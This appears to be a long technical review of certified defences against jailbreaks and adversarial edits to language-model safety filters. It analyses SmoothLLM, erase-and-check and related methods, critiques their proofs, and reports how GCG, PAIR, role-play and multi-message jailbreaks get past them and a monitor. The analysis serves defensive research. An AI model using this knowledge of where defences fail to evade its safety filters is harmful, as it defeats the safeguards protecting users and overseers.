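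Their hand estimate of 2.12 tokens is the average of this bound over the 50 requests, and no second annotator checked it. GPT-4o's average certified radius of 2.02 is close to that, but the two averages could agree even if the individual radii were badly wrong. For example, if the correct radius were two for each of two requests, certified radii of zero and four would still give the correct average. Since the radii cluster at one and four, some errors may well have cancelled out in this way.

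The Human Bound limits an ideal judge, and it limits the detector only if the two classify every nearby message the same way. A purifier that predicts harmful words from context breaks this condition.

A second limit comes from the noise itself. Because the noise treats all tokens alike, it sometimes alters all K decisive ones, with probability β^K. In those copies nothing harmful remains for the detector to find. Even if it flags every other copy,

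p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

Chen and colleagues put this highest possible p_A into the certificate and call the resulting radius the Bayesian Bound. Under masking noise it becomes

d ≤ log(β^K + τ) / log β,

which is always less than K, because τ is above zero. With a tiny threshold, the largest whole number is K − 1 for short requests, the same as the Human Bound. Erasing the decisive words then costs nothing extra.

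A base model that is unstable under noise makes a majority vote hard to certify. After one replacement, the guaranteed vote share is at most β − β^K, where β is the fraction of tokens the noise hides and K is the number of decisive tokens. Whatever the noise level, this is at most 0.25 for K = 2, 0.38 for K = 3 and 0.47 for K = 4. It first passes one half at K = 5, reaching 0.53 when the noise hides about two-thirds of the tokens. So a majority vote can't certify even one replaced token unless the request has at least five decisive tokens, or the purifier guesses the hidden ones. The 50 requests have about three decisive tokens on average, so a useful certificate for them needs a threshold below one half.

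More noise might allow a threshold higher than 0.000046. For a request with two decisive tokens, an ideal detector could certify one replacement at a threshold of 0.2 if the noise hid half the tokens. Chen and colleagues compared thresholds only at 10% noise, so their results don't show what real detectors could achieve with more noise and a moderate threshold.

### Longer requests

Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times within one prompt to see how the limits change with length. Repetition multiplies K because an editor would have to change every copy. The table gives average radii for Llama-3-8B and the average of each bound, with the Bayesian Bound calculated for 25% substitution noise.

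| Times repeated in the prompt | Masking, 10% | Masking, 25% | Substitution, 25% | Bayesian Bound | Human Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

Repetition makes the detector much more stable, because a word hidden in one place is usually visible in another. On the longest prompts, masking noise gives average radii of 3.88 and 6.84, close to the 4 and 7 that a perfect detector would get. Instability has almost disappeared, and the remaining limit comes from the noise rate. At 25% noise, a copy hides eight given tokens only about once in 65,000 times, which is below the threshold, so even a perfect detector can't be certified for an eighth token.

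That threshold reflects the 100,000 copies that Chen and colleagues drew of each ordinary prompt. A million copies without a false alarm would have supported a threshold ten times lower, and unanimous votes could then have certified a fifth token at 10% noise. Certifying a sixth token would take roughly another tenfold increase in copies of both the ordinary and the harmful prompts.

Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap between the two bounds to noise becoming more likely to remove the decisive information as a request gets longer. Their own formula implies that this becomes less likely in this experiment. With K = 3 and 25% noise, one copy in 64 loses all the decisive tokens. After five repetitions K is 15, and the chance is about one in a billion. The gap comes from holding the noise level and the threshold fixed while the text grows. At 50% masking the ceiling would be 14 tokens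 instead of 7, and a request that appears five times could tolerate that much noise. Natural long prompts rarely contain such repetition, though, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to them.

### What the vote share leaves out

The bound is tight, so no proof can get a larger radius from p_A alone. Chen and colleagues call it black-box tight and conclude that better certificates need more information about the base model.

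With 90% masking and a p_A of 0.8, the proof guarantees a vote share of only 0.46 after four replacements. This worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that all the missing votes belong to copies in which those four tokens are hidden, whereas a real detector's mistakes are probably more evenly spread. If the developer measured those copies separately and found that the detector flags 80% of them too, the guarantee would be 0.9⁴ × 0.8, or 0.52, which is a majority. But the attacker chooses the positions, so the developer would have to check every set of four, of which there are 70 in an eight-token message and nearly four million in a hundred-token message.

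Chen and colleagues propose a more general method that measures the vote share on several reference inputs and looks for the worst case only among functions that fit all the measurements. Sorting copies by their probability ratio may no longer be enough to find that worst case. Chen and colleagues also show that the bound can improve if the detector answers only yes or no, without fractional scores. But the exact calculation may have to track exponentially many combinations of copies, so they didn't use it in their experiments.

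A Lipschitz constant for the detector would be another kind of extra knowledge. Suppose that replacing one visible token never changes the score of a copy by more than L. Compare the copies of the original and altered messages that hide the same positions. Each changed token is visible with probability 1 − β, so

g(x′) ≥ p_A − d(1 − β)L.

With 10% masking, p_A = 0.95 and L = 0.2, the vote share stays at or above 0.59 after two replacements. Without the constant L, the proof can't guarantee a vote share above 0.05 after one replacement.

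But a good detector shouldn't have a small L. Changing *secret* to *main* should move its score from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A detector that answers only yes or no has an L of 1 if any single replacement can change its answer. A useful constraint would have to distinguish replacements that change the meaning from those that don't. Chen and colleagues leave Lipschitz constraints to future work.

### Fitting the noise to the text

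If long texts can tolerate more noise than short ones, the noise level should depend on length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for noise that deletes words. Deletion lets the certificate cover inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones, because texts of different lengths can produce the same shortened copy.

Their method keeps roughly the same number of words from every text above the average length. Yelp reviews average 134 words, so a base deletion rate of 90% leaves about 13. For a 500-word review, the rate rises to about 97%, which also leaves about 13 words, whereas a fixed 90% rate would leave 50. For reviews shorter than average, the rate stays at 90%.

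The proof is harder because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues therefore compute a bound for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements within the radius, using the correct rate for each resulting length. Some earlier methods for images chose the noise separately for each input and then adjusted each new certificate to be consistent with those already issued, so a result could depend on which inputs came before.

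On the task of sorting Yelp reviews into five ratings, the average certified radius rose from 0.75 edits with a fixed rate to 0.99, and the gains were clearest among the longest quarter of reviews. Accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 58.6% for the fixed rate and 69.3% without smoothing. A version that tunes the rate for each range of lengths reached a radius of only 0.77. Across four tasks, including this one and others on spam and unreliable news, the average radius improved by more than 50%.

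Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to roughly four or five more edits, because each additional edit to a text of 230 words multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

Fitting the noise to the input has also helped with images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) reports gains of 8.6% to 17.1% on ImageNet, depending on the distance.

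The method offers less for harmful requests. Short requests gain nothing because they get the minimum deletion rate. Long prompts are also a problem if the harmful part is short. The tone of a review is usually spread over many sentences, but an eight-word instruction hidden in a 500-word web page would keep, on average, only 0.2 of its words in each copy. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model, RoBERTa, on texts with deleted words rather than using it unmodified.

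### Measuring the size of a change

A certificate that only counts changed tokens treats replacing *sauce* with *gravy* the same as replacing *sauce* with *gunpowder*. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes a certificate that distinguishes these changes. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used. The method keeps a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, so the guarantee depends on both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move. To cover suffixes, it reserves a fixed number of places, fills them with dummy tokens, and treats an added suffix as a replacement of those tokens.

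Adding noise to embeddings could make the token radius change less abruptly, but the benefit should be greatest when an attacker is limited to near-synonyms. An attacker who can write any suffix can choose tokens whose embeddings are far from those of the dummy tokens, and a guarantee against all suffixes has to allow for the largest such distance. Closeness between embeddings is also an imperfect guide to similarity in meaning, because antonyms often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. Adding the noise requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

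### Discarding the inconvenient copies

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to remove instability by ignoring the altered copies of the input that cause it. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then makes the copies by replacing random words with synonyms, groups them by meaning, and counts only the votes from the largest group.

They applied this to GPT-3.5 through its API, without retraining. The table gives the average radii they report, measured in words. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

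| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| Synonyms, without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| Full method | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The last two rows are hard to accept as worst-case guarantees. The masking proof works because a copy that hides the attacker's word is identical to a copy of the original. In these rows, the noise replaces a word with a synonym instead. If an attacker changes *secret* to *purple*, a copy of the original contains *hidden* and a copy of the altered text contains *violet*, so the copies still depend on which word the attacker wrote.

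Wang and colleagues start from Levine and Feizi's formula, in which an attack can shift the vote by at most Δ. They multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that is supposed to represent how reliably the substitutes preserve the meaning. Levine and Feizi's theorem contains no such factor. Any value below 1 increases the radius by assuming that the attack does less damage, and there is no reason to assume that for an arbitrary base model.

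Grouping the copies causes a separate problem because whether a copy's vote counts then depends on the other copies. The proof requires the base model and the filter together to be a fixed function of one noisy copy. An attacker may also change which group is the largest. Even if the groups stayed the same, discarding copies could increase the share of votes that an attack affects. If the largest group contains half the copies, an attack that affects 10% of all copies could affect 20% of those that count.

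The radius is measured in words of the shortened input, but the attacker edits the full input. Replacing one word in the full input might lead the language model to keep a different selection, which changes several words of the shortened input at once. Wang and colleagues also shortened the input for the two older methods in the table, so those radii have the same weakness.

The attack tests are better evidence for the method. TextBugger, an attack that makes small changes to words, succeeded against Vicuna on 41.3% of SST-2 examples with the full method and 52.3% with masking alone. On AG News, the rates were 29.8% and 47.1%. These results suggest that the filter helps against existing attacks.

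A sound filter would have to apply a fixed rule to each copy separately, and the certificate would have to count every rejected copy as a vote for the wrong answer. Filtering could then never raise p_A.

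## What do SmoothLLM and erase-and-check guarantee?

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check are probably the two best-known defences that a developer can add to a language model without changing its weights. Each comes with a theorem that works differently from the smoothing certificates described so far, which hold for any base model. SmoothLLM's theorem depends on an assumption about how the attack behaves. Erase-and-check's theorem needs neither that assumption nor noise, but it covers only text that an attacker adds to a request the filter already recognizes as harmful.

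### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. A *swap* replaces characters at scattered positions, a *patch* replaces a consecutive run of characters, and an *insert* adds characters between the existing ones. The language model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the other answers. The user therefore gets an answer to a slightly garbled version of the prompt.

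The defence is based on the observation that GCG's gradient-optimized suffixes tend to stop working when a few characters change. *SmoothLLM* reports that GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama-2. Swapping characters in more than six copies of each prompt brought both rates below 1%. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, the rate on Vicuna fell to 13.9%.

The defence also took much less time than the attack. Ten copies took about four seconds per prompt, whereas GCG needed about 256,000 queries and at least 90 minutes to produce one suffix. The main drawback was that the defence lowered the quality of the model's answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 66.1% when SmoothLLM swapped 5% of the characters in 20 copies.

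SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary English until the target complies. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

The SmoothLLM paper also tested an adaptive attack, optimized against a differentiable imitation of the defence, and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. That result now looks too optimistic, because Chen and colleagues later attacked the complete system and bypassed it on about a third of requests.

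### A guarantee for fragile attacks

The theorem concerns a request and an adversarial suffix that together jailbreak the model. The suffix is *k-unstable* if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and works when fewer change. If the suffix is k-unstable, the chance that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer can be calculated with combinatorics.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and that SmoothLLM swaps M characters in each copy. A copy is harmless if at least k of the swaps land in the suffix. If we ignore the small chance that a swap picks the character that was already there, this has the probability

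α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless, which has the probability

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

DSP stands for defence success probability. The original paper mistakenly prints C(M, i) where the first formula has C(m_S, i). Kumarappan and Mehrotra's version does not have this error.

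Suppose a prompt has 20 characters, half of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps four characters in each of ten copies. There are 4,845 ways to choose the four positions in each copy. At least two positions fall in the suffix in 3,435 of these choices, at least three in 1,410, and all four in 210.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One copy is harmless (α) | SmoothLLM returns a safe answer |
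|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 96% |
| 3 | 29% | 14% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 or more | 0% | 0% |

Voting raises the chance of stopping an attack if each altered copy is more likely than not to stop it, and lowers that chance if each copy is more likely to fail. An attack that tolerates just one more changed character can therefore turn a defence that nearly always works into one that nearly always fails, and drawing more copies then makes the failure more certain. The defender can swap more characters to compensate, but doesn't know k, the number of changes needed to break the attack, and every extra swap lowers answer quality.

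The larger problem is that the theorem does not show that any particular suffix is k-unstable. The set of attacks it covers depends on the model, unlike a set such as "any replacement of up to two tokens". A developer can therefore find out whether a suffix belongs to the set only by testing the model on altered versions of that suffix.

The definition is also strict, because it requires *every* suffix of the same length that differs in at least k places to fail. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of equal length for the same request, and they differ in k or more places, then neither is k-unstable and the theorem covers neither. Two independent runs of a suffix search could easily produce such a pair.

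The proof needs slightly less than this, because SmoothLLM only produces copies with at most M changes. But SmoothLLM changes the request as well as the suffix, and the proof also assumes, though the definition doesn't include this, that changing the request never makes the model more likely to comply. If a model refuses a request but answers a misspelled version of it, the formula overstates the protection.

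Chen and colleagues certified a detector under random character replacement without assuming that attacks are fragile, so using character noise does not require that assumption. Their average certified radii were two to four characters.

### Allowing some copies to get through

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if, when at least k of its characters are changed, at most a fraction ε of the altered prompts still jailbreak the model. Setting ε to zero gives the useful half of k-instability, that none of these prompts jailbreak the model. The condition applies to the whole altered prompt, so it also accounts for damage to the request.

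The new bound multiplies the old α by 1 − ε. In the example above with k = 2, an ε of 0.1 lowers α from 71% to 64% and the defence's success probability from 96% to 89%. An ε of 0.3 lowers α to just below 50% and the success probability to about 61%.

To choose k and ε, the developer measures how often known attacks survive i changed characters and fits a curve of the form a·e^(−bi) + c. For GCG suffixes on Llama-2 under swaps, Kumarappan and Mehrotra's fit was

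0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

This falls below 5% at six characters, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters swapped, α is then at least about 93%. They suggest ten copies to reach a success probability of 95%. By their formula, two copies would be enough, since SmoothLLM treats a tie as a refusal.

The constant c is the share of attacks that succeed however many characters change. Under patches it was 4.3% for GCG on Llama-2, so on that fit ε cannot fall below 4.3% for any k. For PAIR's prompts, c was higher and the success rate fell more slowly as more characters changed, which makes sense because their effect depends on meaning, and a reader can still understand a sentence with a few typos.

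This guarantee is more realistic than the original, but it still describes only attacks that somebody has already tried. It is also statistically weak. The formula treats ε as a property of the individual suffix, so that each copy gives the defence another independent chance to break it, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. The curve would still show 5% if one suffix in twenty survived every change and the other nineteen survived none. No number of copies would then stop the one that survived, and an attacker who can test suffixes offline will look for it.

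Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the fitted values may not hold for other models and attacks, and that a developer has to measure them again for each.

### Rewriting the damaged copies

Another way to improve SmoothLLM is to clean up the garbled copies before the model answers them. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) damage characters or words in each copy and then rewrite it, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it. The system answers the original question only if the model complies with a majority of the rewritten copies.

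The rewriting step comes from semantic smoothing, a method that votes over rewritten copies of the prompt without damaging them first. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that the method gave the best balance between robustness and normal performance among the defences tested. Semantic smoothing has no certificate. The usual way to compute one requires comparing how likely each possible paraphrase is for the original prompt and for the attacked one, and nobody has a useful bound on that ratio when a language model writes the paraphrases.

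The theorem for Disrupt-and-Rectify covers any method of this family. Let α be the probability that the model refuses a single altered copy. If

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

then at least half of the N copies produce a refusal with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten copies and δ = 0.05, α has to be at least 89%.

This bound isn't tight, although Lin and colleagues say it is. The exact binomial formula needs an α of only about 70% for the same result. With five copies or fewer, their condition requires an α above 100%, so at this confidence level the theorem gives no guarantee for the two-copy version they offer as a faster option.

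More importantly, the theorem is a general fact about majority votes. It assumes, rather than proves, that the model refuses 89% of the altered copies of a particular attack. Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that α rises at a rate of at least L as the amount of damage increases, which is another way of assuming that attacks are fragile. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant would limit how fast α can rise, and their argument needs a limit on how slowly it rises.

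The experiments are more informative. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna and the share of ordinary prompts for which the model followed the instructions. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack discovers and combines jailbreak strategies. The defences in the last two rows use a small trained network to choose the kind of rewriting for each prompt.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
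|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify is a real improvement on SmoothLLM in practice, because it stops far more attacks and keeps nearly all of the model's usefulness. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR against the defended model directly, PAIR's success rate rose only from 20% to 22%. Still, 38% of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks got through. If the condition of the defence's theorem had held for those prompts, each would have had at most a 5% chance of success, so it can't have held for most of them.

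### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check puts a safety filter in front of the language model. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any of these versions, erase-and-check blocks the prompt.

Suppose the restaurant's assistant receives *Tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce purple ladder Tuesday*, with each word counting as one token. Erasing the last three tokens leaves the original request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check must flag the longer message too. The same argument proves the guarantee for any suffix of up to d tokens, because one of the erased versions is always the original prompt.

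If the filter is itself random, the procedure is at least as likely to flag the attacked prompt as the filter is to flag the clean one. A developer can therefore measure the guarantee using ordinary harmful prompts, without any attacks. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting Llama 2, and it flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. A second filter, based on a much smaller language model called DistilBERT, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. The certified accuracies are therefore 92% and 100% for every value of d.

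When Kumar and colleagues used GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter on its own, a 12-token suffix reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. Erase-and-check guarantees that the same filter catches all of these attacks.

Erase-and-check gets a strong guarantee from a simple argument because a single flag from the filter is enough to block a prompt. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same erased versions. In a majority vote, the many versions added by a long suffix can outvote the original prompt if the filter classifies them as safe. With d = 20, a majority vote could certify suffixes of at most ten tokens, and often fewer. Under the single-flag rule, however, one mistake by the filter also blocks a harmless prompt.

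### What the stronger modes cost

The proof extends to text that the attacker inserts elsewhere, provided that the procedure tries every possible erasure. For one inserted block, it has to try removing each run of up to d consecutive tokens. For infusion, where the added tokens may be scattered through the prompt, it has to try removing each subset of up to d tokens. The table gives the number of filter calls for a received message of 28 tokens.

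| Added tokens covered (d) | Suffix | One inserted block | Infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 82 | 3,683 |
| 6 | 7 | 154 | 499,178 |
| 20 | 21 | 371 | about 267 million |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the DistilBERT filter took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover an inserted block of up to 30 tokens. For infusion, it took 0.32 seconds to cover two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Those prompts averaged about 14 tokens. A 500-token web page has about 21 trillion subsets of six tokens, so the infusion guarantee isn't practical for long inputs.

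False alarms also increase with the number of calls. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, erase-and-check would block about 2% of harmless messages after 21 calls, 31% after 371 and 97% after 3,683. Real mistakes are not independent, because versions of the same message resemble each other, and the measured false-alarm rates were much lower. With Llama 2, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. With DistilBERT, it passed 98% in suffix mode, 98.3% in insertion mode with up to 30 tokens, and 99.2% in infusion mode with up to six.

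DistilBERT did so well partly because Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned it, and included fragments of safe prompts in the training data so that it would learn to label them safe. Erase-and-check wraps this filter, so this version does involve retraining. The Llama 2 version doesn't, but its accuracy on safe prompts dropped faster as the number of checks increased, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens for insertion and three for infusion.

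The safe prompts were also easy. ChatGPT wrote them, and they include requests to describe the life of Marie Curie or the traditions of Halloween, which contain no fragment that a filter is likely to flag. Lin and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance on instructions with specific requirements, where erase-and-check cut Vicuna's success rate from 38.1% to 19.3%. They attribute this to disruption of the prompt. But as Kumar and colleagues describe the method, the language model still receives the original prompt if the filter passes every version, so the drop would have to come from false alarms or a difference in implementation.

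Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants of erase-and-check. One checks a random 30% of the erased suffixes and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmfulness score, and caught over 94% after nine rounds. Neither has a certificate, because the original prompt may not be among the versions it checks. The attacks in these tests also targeted the filter alone, not the complete procedure.

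### When the added text matters

In suffix mode, each extra token of coverage requires only one more filter call, so a developer could set d to the length of the prompt and cover suffixes of any length. But the defence would then flag every prompt that begins with text the filter detects as harmful, whatever comes after it, and a good filter shouldn't do that.

The unlimited guarantee requires the system to flag every message that begins with a request the filter flags, whatever follows it. If the filter flags *Tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce*, the system must also flag a customer with an allergy who writes *Tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce only if it contains nuts*, and a manager who asks *Tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce: how should staff reply to this?* The same applies to someone who quotes a harmful request at the start of a message to report it or have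 it translated. In insertion mode, the system must also flag *Never tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce*, because removing *Never* leaves a forbidden request.

These follow from treating the added text as noise to be removed, when in ordinary language the end of a message often changes what the beginning asks for. They are not mistakes by the filter, and a better filter would make them more certain. This hardly matters when the suffix is gibberish, but the theorem applies equally to gibberish and to a subordinate clause.

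The added text can also make a harmless message harmful. For example, a sentence added after *What is in the sauce?* may turn an innocent question into a request for the recipe. Erase-and-check may still flag the combined message, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only text added to a prompt that the filter already classifies as harmful.

Soon after Kumar and colleagues published the method, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that an attack need not contain a recognizably harmful request. In their example, the filter flagged neither the visible instruction nor the optimized text as harmful, yet the model began to give a harmful answer. They present only one example and only the opening of the answer, and they had trouble making the attack work without any instruction. But one example is enough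 to show that certification against suffixes doesn't cover every jailbreak that uses a suffix.

### A test on public jailbreaks

Both theorems were a response to attacks like GCG, which add a short string to a plain request. Many jailbreaks that circulate online are instead long, fluent stories in which the model plays a character who has no rules, or a group of survivors needs forbidden information. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested several defences on six openly available models, run locally, with 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from more than 40 public sources. The table gives the percentage of single-message attacks that succeeded.

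| Model | Undefended | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

On average, neither defence helped. Semantic smoothing didn't help either, with a mean of 16.0%. A paraphrase that preserves a story's meaning will also preserve a jailbreak that consists of the story. Self-denoising had the lowest mean, 10.7%. Nearly all of that gain came from Granite, whose rate fell from 56% to 28%, while Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36%.

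These results don't contradict either theorem. SmoothLLM's theorem applies if changing a limited number of characters breaks the attack, but a story is still recognisable as a story when a tenth of its characters are wrong. Erase-and-check's theorem applies if removing up to d tokens leaves a request that the filter flags. Pratap and colleagues removed the last 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt, up to an average of 198 tokens, and the success rate was the same each time.

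A developer could in principle extend erase-and-check to harmful requests that have story text before and after them by running the filter on every contiguous passage. A 400-token prompt has about 80,000 such passages, and the filter could raise a false alarm on any of them. Checking every passage still wouldn't help if the harmful request were spread across the whole story.

The most striking result is Phi-4's increase from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise leaves the story intact but damages the surface wording that the model has learned to refuse. SmoothLLM's proof does not cover such an effect, which is quite plausible for a model that was already close to complying.

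I̶t is weaker evidence than it seems, though.

The difference has a p-value of about 0.03, but Pratap and colleagues made 30 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. In the erase-and-check column, DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 attacks without the filter but complied with 11 of them once the filter was added. A filter can only block prompts, so the increase must come from something else, such as randomness in the model's answers, errors by the judge or a departure from the original procedure. If those can add 11 points in one column, they could account for much of the 14 points in another.

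The details of the erase-and-check test raise the same doubt. Pratap and colleagues report 91 successful jailbreaks among cases in which every erased version was "unsafe". If the filter assigned that label, the original procedure would have blocked all 91, since it blocks a prompt when even one version is flagged.

The averages also depend on only two models, because the other four already refused everything without a defence. Llama Guard 3, an automated classifier, judged the responses, and people checked only some of its labels. The prompts were not adapted to the defences, so an attacker who knew the defence could do considerably better.

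The four models with perfect records were all jailbroken in a separate test, in which Pratap and colleagues spread each attack over four messages. The attacks succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, 34.9% against Qwen, 21.0% against Gemma and 5.0% against OLMo. A monitor checked the conversations, but across all six models it flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks.

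## When is a published certificate wrong?

SmoothLLM's theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to attacks that violate its assumption. Some published certificates are wrong in a more basic way, because their radius doesn't follow from the base model's votes on noisy copies of the input. A reader can often detect this with arithmetic alone, by calculating the largest radius the noise would permit if the base model answered correctly on every copy. If the published radius is larger, the proof can't support it for any model.

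This check is especially easy for masking noise and a majority vote, because more than half of the copies must hide all the edited words.

### Broken certificates in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used RanMASK and self-denoising to certify three such models on 100 film-review sentences from SST-2. They then ran three standard attacks, changing no more words than each certificate covered. They also tested their own method, CertMoE, which adds a check on the router to either RanMASK or self-denoising.

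Each cell in the table gives the number of sentences certified, followed by the share of those certificates that the attacks broke.

| Model | RanMASK | RanMASK with CertMoE | Self-denoising | Self-denoising with CertMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94, 33% | 64, 6% | 96, 39% | 42, 12% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89, 39% | 44, 9% | 86, 39% | 22, 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94, 36% | 38, 0% | 90, 36% | 31, 0% |

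Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute wrong certificates to the router. In the two models whose routing they examined, altering the input caused the router to send more than half the tokens to a different set of experts. They argue that the model is then no longer the one the certificate describes.

The smoothing proof allows the path through the network to vary between inputs. It requires only that the base model, which includes the router, process identical noisy copies in the same way. When the noise hides the edited word, the original and attacked sentences produce identical copies, so the router sends them along the same path. When the edited word is visible, the proof already assumes the worst possible answer.

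Routing would matter if it depended on what else the model was processing. For example, if each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens per batch, a copy's answer could depend on which other copies shared its batch, and the base model would no longer be a fixed function of the copy. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran their copies in batches but did not test for this effect. They could do so by comparing the answers for the same copies run alone and in different batches.

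Sampling error could also explain the violations. Each bound was computed from 500 copies at 90% confidence, so up to 10% of the bounds could be too high. On SST-2, a statistical test rules this out as the whole explanation for the two older methods, because violation rates as high as theirs would occur about once in a billion trials or less if the true rate were 10%.

Some recorded violations may be false, however, because the vote on each attacked sentence used only 100 copies. If the right label's true vote share is 0.6, a vote over 100 copies is wrong about 2% of the time. An attack that tries 20 such sentences then has about a 29% chance of at least one false success.

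The masking rate of only 20% is a much bigger problem. In one example, an attack changed *honest* to *franco* in "it is one of the most honest films ever made about hollywood". At this masking rate, the changed word stays visible in about three-quarters of the copies, so the attack may change far more than half the votes. The proof therefore can't certify any sentence of two or more words against even one replaced word, whatever the model. Yet RanMASK issued certificates for at least 89 of the 100 sentences on every model.

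CertMoE's own certificates have the same problem, because it used the same masking rate for both its routing check and its final vote. The routing check is meant to prove that the model will choose its experts from a limited pool. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the attacks broke 6% of certificates when the pool held 20% of the experts, but 45%, 48% and 41% when it held 40%, 60% and 80% respectively. If the pool held all the experts, the routing condition would hold automatically and only the vote would need certifying. So if routing were the cause, violations should not stay above 40% as the pool approaches that size. Wang, Gao and colleagues chose the pool size on separate validation data, which is a reasonable way to tune a filter, but a certificate must hold at any pool size to be sound.

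Another flaw in the routing check is that it counts only the experts a sentence uses most. The model chooses experts separately for each token, so some tokens can use experts outside the pool even when the most-used ones are inside it.

Wang, Gao and colleagues did not test dense models, which lack this kind of routing. In the closest comparison, Zhang and colleagues attacked smoothed versions of Alpaca, a dense model, on SST-2. Changing at most 10% of the words cut accuracy from 84% to between 48% and 52.5% with RanMASK, and from 90% to between 55.5% and 64.5% with self-denoising. These results show that changing a few words can do similar damage without expert routing. They don't show that any certificate failed, because the attacks were not confined to the certified radius.

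The evidence therefore suggests that the radii were miscalculated, and gives little reason to suspect the router. Repeating the test on a dense model would help check this. If the radii are calculated correctly with 20% masking, neither method should issue any one-word certificates for such sentences.

### How RanMASK overstates its radii

The likely source of the impossible certificates is the RanMASK paper itself. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, start from Levine and Feizi's keep-k bound, where Δ is the share of copies that show at least one edited word. They observe that an attack can't remove a correct vote from a copy that was already wrong. If c is the share of correct answers among the copies that show an edited word, the loss is at most cΔ:

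p_A after the attack ≥ p_A − cΔ.

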